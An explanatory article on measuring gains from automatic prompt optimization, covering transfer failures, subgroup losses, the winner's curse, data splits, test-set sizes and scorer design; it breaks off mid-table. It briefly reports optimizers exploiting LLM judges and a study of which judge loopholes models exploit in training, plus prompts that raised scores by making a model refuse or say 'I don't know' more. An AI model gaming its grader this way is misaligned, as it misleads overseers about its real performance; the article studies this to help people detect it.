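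Optimized prompts often fail to carry over to other tasks. To find out why, Gong and Wen (2026) studied individual edits in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*. They collected 2,095 pairs of successive prompts from MIPROv2 searches and recorded how each edit changed accuracy on a fixed set of questions. They then compared edits that added a given feature with edits that did not. To make the two groups comparable, they weighted the edits by how likely each was to add the feature, given the earlier prompt's length, its room for improvement and similar factors.

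Four associations remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons:

| Type of task | What the edit added | Difference in accuracy change |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Reminders such as "make sure to" or "do not" | −10.3 points |
| Logic | Requests to be brief or simple | −8.3 points |
| Sequential tasks | Redundant or irrelevant material | −6.0 points |
| Sequential tasks | Advice to monitor one's own reasoning | +6.2 points |

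The arithmetic result comes mostly from one benchmark, MultiArith, where the unadjusted difference was 28 points, compared with 2 on GSM8K. Average accuracy on the arithmetic tasks started at about 97%, so edits had little room to help. A 28-point loss on such easy problems may also mean that the added text changed the form of the answers more than the arithmetic. One added instruction asked the model to explain clearly how it reached its solution, which could make the final number harder for a scoring program to find.

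Optimizers tend to add reminders after failures, as Gong and Wen point out, so the reminders may be a sign that the prompt was already performing poorly. The study also didn't test finished prompts on other tasks, so it offers a possible reason why transfer fails but doesn't measure how often it does.

*Environment-Grounded Automated Prompt Optimization for LLM Game Agents* (2026) tests prompts optimized for one task on other tasks in the same game environment. Prompts from complex tasks, such as placing one object next to another, transferred best. The search had added advice on navigation and coordinating several steps, which every task requires. Prompts optimized for opening doors transferred poorly because the search had added rules about keys and doors. Searching on varied tasks may therefore produce a more general prompt, even if the optimizer does nothing special to avoid narrow rules.

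### Requirements that nobody scored

Improving a prompt on the tested requirement can also make it worse on another. In *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, Commey (2026) added the same general advice to prompts for several tasks, including extracting information as bare JSON and answering questions from supplied text with citations. The table shows how many of 30 cases passed every check.

| Model and task | Original prompt | General rules added | Full system prompt added |
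|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, extraction | 4 | 22 | 30 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, cited answers | 26 | 9 | 16 |
| Llama 3 8B, extraction | 0 | 2 | 28 |
| Llama 3 8B, cited answers | 19 | 22 | 16 |

The general rules raised Qwen's extraction score by 18 cases and lowered its score on cited answers by 17. Someone who tested only extraction, even on many new cases, would have seen a large, real improvement. Commey also tried advice that told the model to respect each task's format and sources. With this advice, Qwen passed 21 of the cited-answer cases, still fewer than with the original prompt.

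Extraction scores were low at the start mostly because of code fences and explanations around the JSON. The checks on cited answers looked only for citation marks and expected words, so a correct answer could fail. Commey built many of the cases from templates and ran each one once, so the results are less certain than they would be with 30 independent cases. The rules were also handwritten, so the experiment doesn't show how often an optimizer would produce similar ones. Han and Kim tested real optimizers and found less damage of this kind.

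Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) give an example in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*. They studied questions with false premises, such as when Anne Frank gave birth to Goethe. Their seed prompt told the model only to answer the question. GEPA optimized this prompt on false-premise questions alone in one condition, and on both false-premise and ordinary questions in another. Gemini 3 Flash answered the questions, wrote the prompt revisions and graded the answers from 1 to 5, with 0 for gibberish.

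The table shows the percentage of answers written without access to outside documents that scored 5. An answer to a false-premise question scores 5 if it identifies and corrects the error, while an answer to an ordinary question scores 5 if it doesn't challenge the question, even if the answer is wrong. Cancer-Myth's questions come from imagined patients, and CREPE's come from an internet forum.

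| Prompt | Cancer-Myth, false premise | Cancer-Myth, ordinary | CREPE, false premise | CREPE, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 29 | 100 | 70 | 100 |
| GEPA, false premises only | 97 | 21 | 81 | 78 |
| GEPA, both kinds | 50 | 96 | 81 | 86 |

All these figures come from test questions that the search never used. A test with only false-premise questions would have made the Cancer-Myth prompt look very successful, although it made the model challenge about three-quarters of the ordinary questions. On a third benchmark, made up of real search-engine queries, the prompt optimized on false premises made little difference for either kind of question.

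The damage on Cancer-Myth may have occurred because Gemini often fails to recognize true premises. When Wang and colleagues gave it single premises from this benchmark to check, it rejected 93% of the false ones but accepted only 33% of the true ones. Telling such a model to check every premise will produce many false corrections.

Whether an optimized prompt does better in use depends on how often users ask each kind of question. On Cancer-Myth, the seed prompt averaged 2.19 on false-premise questions and 5.00 on ordinary ones, while the prompt optimized on false premises averaged 4.90 and 2.56. The optimized prompt is better overall only if more than about 47% of questions have a false premise. Wang and colleagues found false premises in 13 of 100 questions from real chatbot conversations, though they expect a higher rate in fields such as medicine. At 13%, the seed prompt would average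 4.63 and the optimized prompt 2.86.

Adding ordinary questions to the search helped, but their proportion matters too. On CREPE, the prompt optimized on both kinds of question scores about the same as the seed when half the questions have false premises (4.45 and 4.43). When only 13% do, it scores lower than the seed (4.56 and 4.85). The search used 50 validation questions of each kind, so false-premise questions had about four times the weight they would have in ordinary use.

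### Groups hidden in an average

Suppose 90% of the billing company's customers write in English and 10% in Spanish. A new prompt raises accuracy by 4 points in English and lowers it by 10 in Spanish. Average accuracy still rises by 2.6 points, and a larger test set would only confirm that rise. Something similar happened in many of Hamm and Zhang's prompt-editing runs.

A common remedy is to report the worst group's score, so the gain is the lowest group score under the new prompt minus the lowest under the seed prompt. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* examines this gain with Gemma 3 12B on three tasks: detecting toxic comments that mention different identities (CivilComments), detecting contradictions in ten genres of text (MultiNLI), and detecting toxic comments in six languages. It uses prompts from several optimizers, including GEPA, and 11 one-line edits that only made the seed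 stricter or more lenient.

A prompt's measured gain can be too high because the prompt was chosen as the best of many. On CivilComments, the best of 36 prompts improved the worst-group score by 1.9 points, but the best of 36 prompts with no real advantage would appear to gain 2.7 points on average. On MultiNLI, the best gain was 3.8 points, compared with 1.4 expected by chance, so it was probably real.

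The winner's curse is stronger for the worst-group score than for an average over the whole test set, because each group contains only some of the examples and the group with the lowest score can change by luck. In these tests, chance raised the worst-group score about three times as much as the overall score. To isolate the effect of smaller groups, the researchers divided the MultiNLI examples into random groups without changing any of the model's answers. With one group, 17 of 22 optimized prompts showed a significant gain, but with ten groups, typically none did.

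The worst-group gain can also understate an improvement. With the seed prompt, accuracy was lowest in Amharic, at 72.1%. One of GEPA's prompts raised it to 78.2%, a significant gain. German slipped to 74.5%, a drop well within the noise, and became the new worst language. The reported gain was therefore only 2.4 points, even though Amharic had gained 6.1.

This error always goes in the same direction. The new minimum can't be higher than the new score of the group that was worst at the start, so the worst-group gain can't exceed that group's own gain. Reporting both numbers shows whether the prompt raised the minimum and whether it helped the group that started out worst.

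### The same prompt on another model

Four of the optimized prompts produced a significant gain for the group that was worst at the start, two on Amharic and two on one MultiNLI genre. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* tested these prompts unchanged on GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-235B, which had been about as accurate as Gemma with the seed prompt. None of the gains held on either model. Both MultiNLI prompts caused significant losses on GPT-4o-mini, and one also did on Qwen3-235B.

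Selection luck can't easily explain these reversals. A lucky gain should shrink towards zero in a new test, not become a significant loss. In all eight comparisons, the effect on the other model was significantly worse than on Gemma, by 3.8 to 9.8 points. The prompts had probably corrected errors particular to Gemma. Still, the evidence comes from only four prompts, all for tasks with two possible answers.

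*Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues, 2026) tested six optimizers on eight models, using 559 chess puzzles for the searches and another 559 for testing. The prompt that most improved the model it was optimized for made five of the seven other models worse, although some models did benefit from prompts optimized for another model. If a prompt changes the outcome on 10% of the puzzles, differences below about 3 points could be noise.

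It's hard to predict whether a prompt that helps one model will help another, even when both make the same mistakes. *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks* (2026) tested this with instructions derived from failures on programming tasks. The models tended to fail on the same problems, but this overlap only weakly predicted whether a prompt's gain would transfer.

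*When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) describes moving a question-answering system from Claude 3 Haiku to Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. The prompt tuned for the old model worked surprisingly well on the new one, and neither manual nor automatic adaptation clearly improved it. Prompts optimized with MIPROv2 reduced errors on the basic test set, largely by making the model answer "I don't know" more often, but they lowered accuracy on questions from HotpotQA.

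These studies mostly compare models from different companies. Upgrading to a newer version of the same model is more common, but there is little controlled evidence about how optimized prompts perform after such an upgrade. In the closest test, Fu and colleagues moved prompts from Qwen2.5-7B to the larger Qwen2.5-32B. On the harder puzzles, TextReg's lead over TextGrad shrank to between 1 and 2.2 points, but the comparison did not include the seed prompt, so it is unclear whether either optimized prompt still helped.

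### Failures reported from production

Very few companies have published accounts of prompts that failed after deployment. Wahi's report is the most detailed account involving automatic optimization. Other accounts describe prompts that people maintained by hand or with a model's help, and the companies are the only source for them.

Upsun, a cloud-hosting company, describes one example in *Prompts are the new legacy code*, an undated article about an agent that reviews code. The company tested the agent on 25 handwritten cases. When the agent failed a case, developers asked a model for a fix to the prompt and merged it if it looked general enough. After months of this, they cut the prompt by about 80%, and the agent then failed cases it had passed with the old prompt. According to Upsun, it had passed five of these only because the old prompt contained a phrase that matched them.

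No automatic optimizer was involved, but the process resembled one because developers kept making changes that fixed known failures. Upsun removed the five cases and reports that the shorter prompt gave reviews of the same quality at less than half the cost. The explanation is plausible, but removing cases after a new prompt has failed them also makes that prompt look better. Fresh cases would have been a fairer test, and Upsun reports no measurement of how either prompt performed for customers.

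The same article describes a clearer failure in another agent, which looks for performance problems. The agent found a problem but did not report it, because someone had added a narrow rule for an unrelated case. Upsun doesn't say how often this happened or whether it affected a customer.

A new model version can also break existing prompts, as the software company Tursio describes in *Prompt Migration* (2025). Its developers run a set of tests on the new version, rewrite the prompts that fail, and then check that the current workload still runs properly. The first migration took a couple of months, and the company says this procedure cut the time to a couple of weeks. The work required suggests the prompts depended heavily on the old model, but it doesn't show that optimized prompts are more fragile than ordinary ones.

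None of these accounts compares a prompt's gain before launch with its gain in live use, so the 2-point loss in the billing example has no good real-world counterpart. The controlled studies are more useful for identifying what can go wrong than for estimating how often it does.

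## How should examples be divided, how many are needed, and what should be reported?

The billing company could have learned that its 20-point gain was really about 8 points by setting aside a few hundred archived questions before the search. It would have needed to keep those questions out of the search and to have enough of them to tell a real gain from noise.

### Collecting and grouping the examples

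The examples should resemble the inputs the prompt will receive in use. *Automating eval design and hillclimbing with Claude* (Martin, 2026) describes how Anthropic's tools gather examples for an evaluation. The tools draw first on records of real use, then on bug reports and support tickets, then on five or ten handwritten cases, and last on model-written cases.

Martin advises against choosing cases because today's model fails them, since the evaluation may then measure one model's weaknesses. This can also create a false gain. Suppose a model randomly gets each of 100 borderline questions right half the time. If only the 50 or so it gets wrong today are kept, the same model with the same prompt will get about 25 of them right tomorrow. A rewritten prompt that was no better would therefore seem to raise accuracy from 0 to 50%. Failures from real use can go into the data, but the seed prompt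 has to be run on them again to measure its baseline accuracy.

Some guides recommend equal numbers of each kind of example, which makes performance on rare kinds easier to measure but distorts the average. Suppose billing disputes are 10% of real questions but half of the test set, and a new prompt gains 10 points on disputes and 2 on everything else. The average gain on the test set is 6 points, but the gain in real use would be 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 points. The average should weight each kind by its share of real questions.

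Groups of related examples should be kept in a single set. Three messages from one customer about the same wrong charge, for instance, are almost the same question. If one is in the training set and another is in the test set, a prompt that copied the first answer will also get the second right, and this will look like success on new data. Lumer and colleagues kept all questions from one news article in the same set.

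The right grouping depends on what will be new after launch. A company that expects new customers should group examples by customer, and one that will review new contracts should group them by contract. Questions about the company's late fee can still appear in all three sets, because the fee applies to both old and new customers. If questions change over time, the latest month's questions make a better test set than a random sample, because they include some of the distribution shift the prompt will face.

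### Freezing the split and opening the test set once

The company then randomly assigns whole groups to the three sets, ensuring that each set includes every important kind of question. It records the split, the metric, the seed prompt and its target gain. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) recommends setting the target in advance so that people know when to stop refining a prompt. A fixed split also prevents anyone from removing inconvenient test cases later, as Upsun did with five cases that its shorter prompt failed.

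Neither the optimizer nor the people working on the prompt must see the test set during the search. If a developer reads a failed test question and edits the prompt in response, that question has become a training example.

After the search, the company runs the seed and the winner on every test question at about the same time, with the same model version and settings. It runs the seed again because the seed's validation score may be wrong, as it probably was in one of the SkillOpt runs. The company uses the test set only once because any choice it makes after seeing the scores is another round of selection.

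Anthropic's *hillclimb* command is a practical version of this procedure. According to Martin, it improves an application one change at a time and uses held-out examples to catch overfitting. A Chinese account of one of Martin's talks, 虎嗅网's *Anthropic 工程师：别再用老办法写提示词了，它正在拖累你的Claude* (2026), adds that the command splits the examples into training and test sets and bases its changes only on failures in the training set. If the command also uses the held-out score to choose which changes to keep, the held-out set is a validation set, and the final measurement needs a third set.

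Husain (2026), in *Claude's new auto eval tool*, tried Anthropic's tools on conversations from an apartment-leasing assistant. The tools found real problems, but they prompted the user to decide what to measure before anyone had read the conversations. Husain would hold off on using them and recommends looking at the data first. The company can do this without spoiling the test by setting aside the test groups before reading the rest.

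### How many test examples?

The variance formula for a measured gain also gives the size of the test set. Suppose the winner changes the outcome on a quarter of the examples and truly gains 5 points. The standard error is then √((0.25 − 0.05²)/n):

| Test examples | Standard error | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.7 points | ±31 points |
| 20 | 11.1 points | ±22 points |
| 50 | 7.0 points | ±14 points |
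| 200 | 3.5 points | ±7 points |
| 400 | 2.5 points | ±5 points |
| 500 | 2.2 points | ±4 points |

With about 400 examples, the true gain is two standard errors from zero, so the measured gain will fall short of statistical significance about half the time. The company needs about 780 examples for an 80% chance of a significant result.

The number of examples needed depends strongly on the size of the gain. It takes about 100 examples to put a 10-point gain two standard errors from zero, and about 2,500 for a 2-point gain. The number also depends on churn, the share of outcomes that the new prompt changes. If churn is only 10%, about 160 examples are enough for a 5-point gain. The company can estimate churn from the validation results before it decides how many test questions to label.

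These figures assume independent examples. Suppose the company has 400 test questions, ten from each of 40 customers, and the changes in outcome for two questions from the same customer have a correlation of 0.1. The variance of the average gain is then 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times as large as it would be if the questions were independent, so the 400 questions give about as much precision as 210 independent ones. To get a confidence interval that accounts for this correlation, the company can resample whole customers with replacement many times, calculate the average gain each time, and record how much it varies.

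### Dividing 50, 200 and 1,000 examples

The table gives reasonable starting points, though no division is best for every task. The standard errors again assume 25% churn and a true gain of 5 points.

| Examples | Training | Validation | Test | Standard error of the test gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 30 | 10, rotated five times | 7 points at best |
| 200 | 30 | 70 | 100 | 5 points |
| 1,000 | 100 | 300 | 600 | 2 points |

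Training sets are small because prompt optimizers read few examples. GEPA uses three per round by default, and Melcer and colleagues used 30 in total. The validation set should be larger, because the winning prompt's score then depends less on luck.

With 50 examples, a single test set of 10 can reveal only a very large gain or loss. Nested cross-validation makes better use of the examples by testing on each of them once. The company divides them into five parts and runs the whole search five times, each time testing the winning prompt and the seed prompt on the part that the search didn't use. The result is the average gain from the search procedure, not the gain from any one prompt. The company would usually then run a sixth search on all 50 examples and launch the winning prompt, even though it hasn't tested that prompt on held-out examples. If six searches cost too much, it can run one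 search with few candidates and collect test questions after launch.

With 200 examples, the test can confirm a gain of about 10 points. With 1,000, it can usually confirm a gain of 5 to 6 points. Judging by Hu and Tang's results with 256 validation examples, 300 are enough to keep the effect of luck on selection fairly small.

A larger test set leaves fewer examples for choosing the prompt. A test set is worth holding out when a poor result would make the company keep the seed prompt, or when somebody will rely on the reported gain. Otherwise, its examples would be more useful in the validation set.

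### What tool makers recommend

Tool makers recommend much smaller datasets. Datadog's *Prompt Optimization* suggests 50 to 100 records. Comet's *Optimizer Frequently Asked Questions*, on its optimizer Opik, suggests starting with at least 10. Microsoft's *Agent optimizer in Foundry Agent Service overview (preview)* (2026) calls 5 to 10 tasks a "good balance of speed and coverage".

| Tool | Recommended size | What happens by default |
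|---|---|---|
| Datadog | 50–100 records | The same records serve for feedback and scoring |
| Opik (Comet) | at least 10 samples | The training set also serves as the validation set |
| Foundry (Microsoft) | 5–10 tasks | The command-line version uses three general coding tasks with 25 criteria |

Datadog offers an optional split of 60% training, 20% validation and 20% test. With the recommended 50 to 100 records, the test set has 10 to 20 examples, so the standard error of a gain would be 11 to 16 points. The tool scores the best prompt on the test set but not the seed prompt, so it doesn't measure the gain there. Datadog advises users to compare the best prompt's validation and test scores and to treat a large gap as a sign of overfitting. But with 20 examples in each set and an accuracy of about 80%, chance alone can produce a gap of 25 points.

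The 60% share for training also seems too large. In each iteration, the optimizer receives one random example for each label, such as "correct prediction" or "incorrect prediction". With two labels and the default five iterations, it receives at most 10 examples, although the split reserves 30 to 60. Datadog shuffles individual records, so related ones can end up in different sets. Users can avoid the most serious of these problems by supplying a separate test dataset made up of whole groups of related records and running the seed prompt on it themselves.

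Comet advises users to supply a validation set and put 70 or 80% of the examples into training. With 10 examples, that leaves two or three for validation. Comet's *Define datasets* treats a separate test set as optional but recommends using one to score the final prompt. It also tells users not to change a dataset during a run, which keeps the scores of early and late candidates comparable.

In Microsoft's workflow, the user chooses one evaluation dataset, compares the candidates' scores with the baseline, and applies the best candidate without a separate test. Microsoft counts five tasks with four criteria each as 20 "evaluation signals", but the four criteria grade the same response and often pass or fail together. If their correlation is 0.5, the 20 signals provide about as much information as eight independent ones.

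Foundry at least tries few candidates, four by default. Under the earlier assumptions (20% churn, with half the noise shared), the highest-scoring of four equally good candidates would still appear to gain about 15 points on five tasks scored right or wrong, and about 10 points on ten. Partial credit for some of the criteria would reduce this apparent gain somewhat. Microsoft suggests using more than 20 tasks for final validation and doesn't recommend the preview for production.

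These recommendations are better suited to finding a prompt than to measuring its gain. In Hu and Tang's GEPA runs, prompts chosen with 16 validation examples were no worse than those chosen with 256. The first rewrite of a bare prompt may also gain 20 or 30 points, which is large enough to detect with even a small set. But a user who follows the defaults can't reliably tell how much of the winning score is real.

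### Using a test set more than once

A company that optimizes its prompt every month may not be able to label a new test set each time. Reusing the old one does limited harm if people see only the scores. If the test set has 400 examples, each new prompt changes whether the answer is correct on 25% of them, and half the noise is shared between prompts, the highest-scoring of three equally good prompts would seem to gain 1.5 points, and the highest-scoring of ten about 2.7. Letting the optimizer read the test examples does far more harm, as in Mitra and Mahmud's hearsay diagnostic.

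The simplest remedy is to keep several sealed test sets, use each for only one decision, then add it to the validation set. Two methods from 2015 instead limit how much the scores reveal about the test set.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) designed the first in *The reusable holdout*. In prompt search, a program would keep the test set hidden and answer requests for a prompt's gain as follows:

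1. It computes the gain on both the validation set and the test set.
2. If the two gains differ by less than a threshold, to which the program adds a little random noise, it returns the validation gain.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the test gain with some noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

In the second step, the user learns only that the validation gain was about right. In the third, the noise hides the effect of any single test example, so later prompts can't easily adapt to it. The user can make a very large number of requests, because the required number of test examples grows only with the logarithm of that number. The limit on disagreements matters more, since allowing four times as many disagreements requires about twice as many test examples.

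Dwork and colleagues demonstrated the method on data with random labels, using 10,000 training and 10,000 holdout examples and a threshold of 4 points. No classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50%, but ordinary reuse of the holdout set produced a reported accuracy of about 63%. With the method, reported accuracy stayed near 50%.

Few prompt searches have that much data. The threshold has to exceed the difference that chance produces between the two sets. With 200 examples in each set and 25% churn, that difference has a standard error of 5 points. A sensible threshold is then about 10 points, and the program would miss any smaller overstatement. With 10,000 examples in each set, the standard error is 0.7 points. A prompt that scored best on the validation set is also likely to trigger the third step, so the budget may not last long.

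Blum and Hardt (2015) developed *The Ladder* for machine-learning competitions, in which teams submit many models and see their scores on a public leaderboard. Applied to prompts, it works like this:

1. The program stores the best test score so far.
2. When a new prompt arrives, the program scores it on the test set without showing the result.
3. If the score beats the stored one by more than a fixed step, the program rounds it to the nearest step, then stores and publishes it.
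4. Otherwise, it publishes the old score again.

The Ladder gives only the best score so far, so most submissions reveal almost nothing. With a step of 5 points, the published score can rise at most 20 times, however many prompts people submit. People also can't tell whether a failed prompt was slightly or much worse than the best one.

Its guarantee also needs a lot of data. For k submissions and n test examples, the possible error of the published score is proportional to

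(ln(kn)/n)^(1/3)

With 20 submissions and without the constant factor, this error bound is 28 points for 400 examples and 11 points for 10,000. The guarantee holds even when people deliberately try to exploit the leaderboard, so ordinary use should cause smaller errors. A more practical version sets the step to one standard error of the difference between the new submission and the best one so far, which is 2.5 points on 400 examples with 25% churn.

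### SIREN

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, propose a method called SIREN that uses one pool of fresh examples both to choose among a search's best prompts and to estimate the resulting score. After the search, the user freezes a shortlist of prompts. SIREN divides the pool in half at random and scores every prompt on the first half. It converts each score s into a weight:

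weight of prompt k = exp(s_k/τ) / sum of exp(s_j/τ) over the shortlist

It then scores the prompts on the second half and takes the weighted average of their scores. It repeats this for ten random splits and averages the results. The final number estimates the expected score of a prompt picked at random with these weights. A small τ puts nearly all the weight on the top prompt, and a large τ spreads it evenly.

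SIREN computes the confidence interval with a form of bootstrap that doesn't require any new searches. It first calculates how much each example influences the final number, both by changing the weights and by changing the scores they apply to. It then subtracts the average influence from each example's influence, multiplies each result by a random number from a normal distribution, and adds up the products. The spread of these sums over 2,000 repetitions gives the interval. The method assumes that examples are independent, so related examples would have to share a random number.

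In a simulation with 50 equally good prompts and 500 examples, the top prompt's score was 4.3 points too high on average, and its ordinary 95% interval contained the true value only 49% of the time. SIREN's interval contained it 94% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues then tested SIREN on mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice benchmark. They tested 176 combinations of 11 open-weight models, two optimizers (random search and DSPy's MIPROv2), four search budgets and the two subjects. The shortlists had 6 or 10 prompts, and the pools had 1,251 mathematics and 1,101 law questions. The winning prompt's raw score was 1.0 to 3.1 points above the reference value on average, depending on the subject and optimizer. SIREN's average error was at most 0.2 points.

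This is weaker evidence of a winner's curse than it seems, because the reference value was the expected score under SIREN's own weights, with τ = 1, rather than the true score of the winning prompt. Scores run from 0 to 1, so these weights are nearly equal. If one of ten prompts scores 0.40 and the other nine score 0.30, the best prompt gets a weight of only 10.9%. The reference is therefore close to the average score of the shortlist, and anyone who launches the best prompt should expect a higher score.

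For example, on the mathematics questions with Qwen2.5-3B, MIPROv2 and the smallest budget, the default prompt scored 24.9%, the best prompt on the shortlist scored 32.2%, and SIREN gave 27.8%. When Zhang and colleagues repeatedly picked the top prompt on one half of the questions and scored it on the other half, the scores averaged 30.6%. Most of the gap between the best prompt's score and SIREN's figure came from SIREN including weaker prompts in its average.

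In a separate analysis, Zhang and colleagues compared each method with its own target. The average error was 0.22 points for the winner's raw score and 0.24 for SIREN, and each method correctly showed whether optimization had helped in 165 of 176 cases. But this analysis treated the observed questions as the whole population, so it couldn't detect any luck the winner had on those questions.

Zhang and colleagues obtained better evidence by checking with new questions. They ran 20 complete searches on the law questions with Qwen3-8B, using nested cross-validation. SIREN's estimates averaged 32.7%. On the outer test questions, the same weighted choice averaged 32.0% and the winning prompts averaged 32.4%. The three figures are close, but they come from one model and one subject.

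SIREN's mathematical guarantee holds only for large pools and covers a fixed shortlist and a smooth rule for choosing from it. When SIREN always picked the top prompt instead, coverage fell to 89.8% in simulations with near ties. The guarantee doesn't cover prompts that another search might find. Zhang and colleagues compared one run's weighted choice with the average winner of ten searches and found a difference of −0.5 points. The interval, from −3.0 to 1.9, was too wide to show that the two were equivalent.

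SIREN may be useful for comparing optimizers, or different budgets for the same optimizer, on a large benchmark. A company that wants to launch one prompt can more simply choose it by validation score and measure its gain directly on an unused test set.

### What to report

A useful report lets readers judge both the prompt and the search that produced it. For the billing company, it might contain the following (again with invented numbers):

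| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Gain over the seed, LLM judge | 8.0 points on 600 test questions, 95% interval 4.1 to 11.9 |
| Fixed and broken answers | 99 fixed, 51 broken |
| Search | 20-point gain on 40 validation questions, best of 30 candidates |
| Winners of two repeat searches | 6.5 and 3.5 points on the same test questions |
| Hand-written prompt | 5.0 points on the same test questions |
| Cost | 1,500 task attempts per search; prompt grew from 60 to 900 tokens |

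The gain is a paired difference because both prompts ran on the same 600 questions. Its interval reflects only the uncertainty from the choice of questions. The repeat searches show how much the result also depends on the run, and their winning prompts gained less. The company should choose the prompt to launch by validation score and report all three test gains. Reporting only the highest would tend to overstate the improvement, which is another case of the winner's curse.

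Knowing the number of candidates helps readers judge the 20-point validation gain. Under the earlier assumptions, choosing the highest scorer among 30 equally good candidates on 40 questions would produce a gain of about 10 points by luck alone.

The 51 broken answers should be examined separately, because if most of them come from one kind of customer, the company may want to keep the old prompt for that group. Chance also accounts for some of the changes. Zhang and colleagues ran five prompts ten times on 1,001 law questions at a temperature of 1, a setting that makes answers vary. They found that 11.6% of the question-and-prompt pairs were sometimes right and sometimes wrong. A report should therefore state the settings and the number of runs per question. It should also state the model version because, as Fang and colleagues note, providers can change a model without notice.

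Cost should be reported with the score because a longer prompt makes every answer more expensive. Savings can also be the main result. 虎嗅网 reports that in a customer-support example from Martin's talk, an automatic search over models, reasoning effort and prompts improved performance and cut costs by 90%.

Comparing the optimized prompt with a hand-written one shows whether the search was worth running. In this example, the optimized prompt scored only 3 points higher. If the two prompts give different outcomes on 20% of the questions, the 95% interval for that advantage runs from −0.6 to 6.6 points. The company has good evidence that the seed prompt needed improvement, but not that improving it required an optimizer.

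## Which safeguards in the metric and the search keep the score meaningful?

With 600 test questions, the billing company can measure fairly precisely how much the LLM judge's scores improve, but the extra questions don't correct the judge's errors. The company should look for those errors before the search can select prompts that exploit them. It can then limit how the search may change the prompt.

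### Designing the metric

OpenAI's *Graders*, a guide to scoring model outputs, recommends simple text comparisons for answers such as the name of a city, and an LLM judge for open-ended answers that code can't grade. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* also recommends fixed rules where they work. OpenAI is retiring the product its guide was written for, but the advice applies to any scorer.

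Fixed scoring rules don't have to require an exact match. Raschka, who writes about machine learning, suggests comparing the fields of a JSON object instead of its raw text, running unit tests on code, and allowing a tolerance for numbers. A badly chosen rule can hide most of a model's ability. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark of reproducing published research, partly because the scorer required 96.124991 and rejected 96.12. After Anthropic fixed several such faults and ran the model in a less restrictive setup, it scored 95%. Anthropic doesn't say how much each change contributed.

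Raschka also advises basing the normalization rules on the task and not adjusting them after seeing a model's mistakes. A company that loosens the scorer whenever its favorite prompt fails is fitting the metric to the prompt. If it finds a real fault in the scorer, it should fix the fault and rescore the seed prompt and every candidate.

An output that the scorer can't read should get the worst possible score. OpenAI's graders return 0 when a judge's reply isn't a number or the scoring code crashes. That is the worst grade on a scale from 0 to 1, but users can set a different range, and OpenAI's guide suggests −1 for answers that miss a condition. On that scale, an answer that causes the judge to reply in prose gets 0 and scores higher than an answer that the judge graded as bad.

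If the metric is an average error, an unreadable rating should count as the largest possible error. On a scale from 1 to 5, that is 4 points when the reference is 1 or 5, and 2 points when it is 3. Under this rule, the prompt whose rubric an optimizer had replaced with a placeholder would have had an average error of at least 2 instead of 0.92, and the search would have discarded it. The company should rerun requests that fail because of a server problem, since those failures have nothing to do with the prompt.

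Each requirement needs its own score, because an average can rise while fewer outputs meet every requirement. One of OpenAI's examples averages the grades for an extracted name and email address, so an output with the wrong address can still score 0.5. Suppose a metric averages correctness and format in the same way. Under the seed prompt, 60 of 100 answers are correct and in the right format, and the other 40 are neither. Under a new prompt, 40 answers are both, and the other 60 are correct but in the wrong format. The average rises from 0.60 to 0.70, while the number of usable answers falls from 60 to 40.

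OpenAI recommends scores that rise gradually as answers improve because they help an optimizer find which changes matter. A company can use such scores during the search, as long as it also tracks each requirement and the share of answers that meet all of them. Anthropic suggests a separate judge for each requirement that needs one, which also makes it possible to give the optimizer itemized feedback, as Lumer and colleagues did.

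### Testing the scorer before the search

A scorer is a program, and the company can test it with answers whose correct grades it already knows. Suppose a customer asks about the late fee and the reference answer is $15:

| Test answer | Correct result | Fault that a wrong result would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| An empty answer | fail | a generous default score |
| "$10, $15 or $20" | fail | credit for any text containing the reference |
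| Fluent billing terms with the wrong fee | fail | credit for vocabulary or style |
| "Fifteen dollars" | pass | too strict about form |
| An expert's answer | pass | a broken question or reference |

The company should also submit one stock reply to every question. This shows how high a prompt can score without using the question, and would have revealed how well a constant rating of 3 does on Wahi's code metric. Anthropic recommends a reference solution for every task, a known correct output that passes every grader. It adds that a task is probably broken if capable models fail it in every one of many attempts.

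OpenAI suggests testing a judge by checking that its scores put several answers in the same order as experts' rankings. In reinforcement learning experiments, *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) showed that auditing a judge and a model before training can help predict which of the judge's flaws the model will exploit first.

The company also needs human grades for ordinary answers, excluding any it used to write the judge's rubric. Human grades can be unreliable too. In hamel.dev's *Case Study*, two annotators agreed less often than chance, and the team had to rewrite its rubric and relabel the data. Anthropic considers a task good if two experts would independently reach the same verdict. It also suggests letting the judge answer "Unknown" when it lacks information. If the company allows this, it has to decide how to score "Unknown", because a search could learn to produce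 answers that the judge can't assess.

To show whether a search has exploited the judge, experts have to grade answers from both the seed prompt and the winning prompt without knowing which prompt produced each answer. The false part of the gain is the judge's average error on the winning prompt's answers minus its average error on the seed prompt's answers.

Measuring this difference takes many grades. Suppose the judge disagrees with the experts on 20% of answers, errs equally often in both directions, and makes independent errors under the two prompts. The standard error of the difference is then √(0.4/n), or 6.3 points if the experts grade both answers to 100 questions. A sample of that size is enough to expose a false gain as large as the 57 points in Wahi's vocabulary case, but the billing company's 3-point loss would need about 1,800 questions to be two standard errors from zero. Fewer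 questions are enough if the judge makes the same mistakes under both prompts, because those mistakes cancel out.

### Six attempts to improve a judge

Wahi tried to improve the judge that rates code from 1 to 5. In each of six rounds, the judge rated the same 54 repositories, and Wahi compared its ratings with reference scores. The percentages correspond to whole numbers of repositories:

| Round | Change to the judge's prompt | Exact agreement | Average error |
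|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 46.3% (25) | 0.67 |
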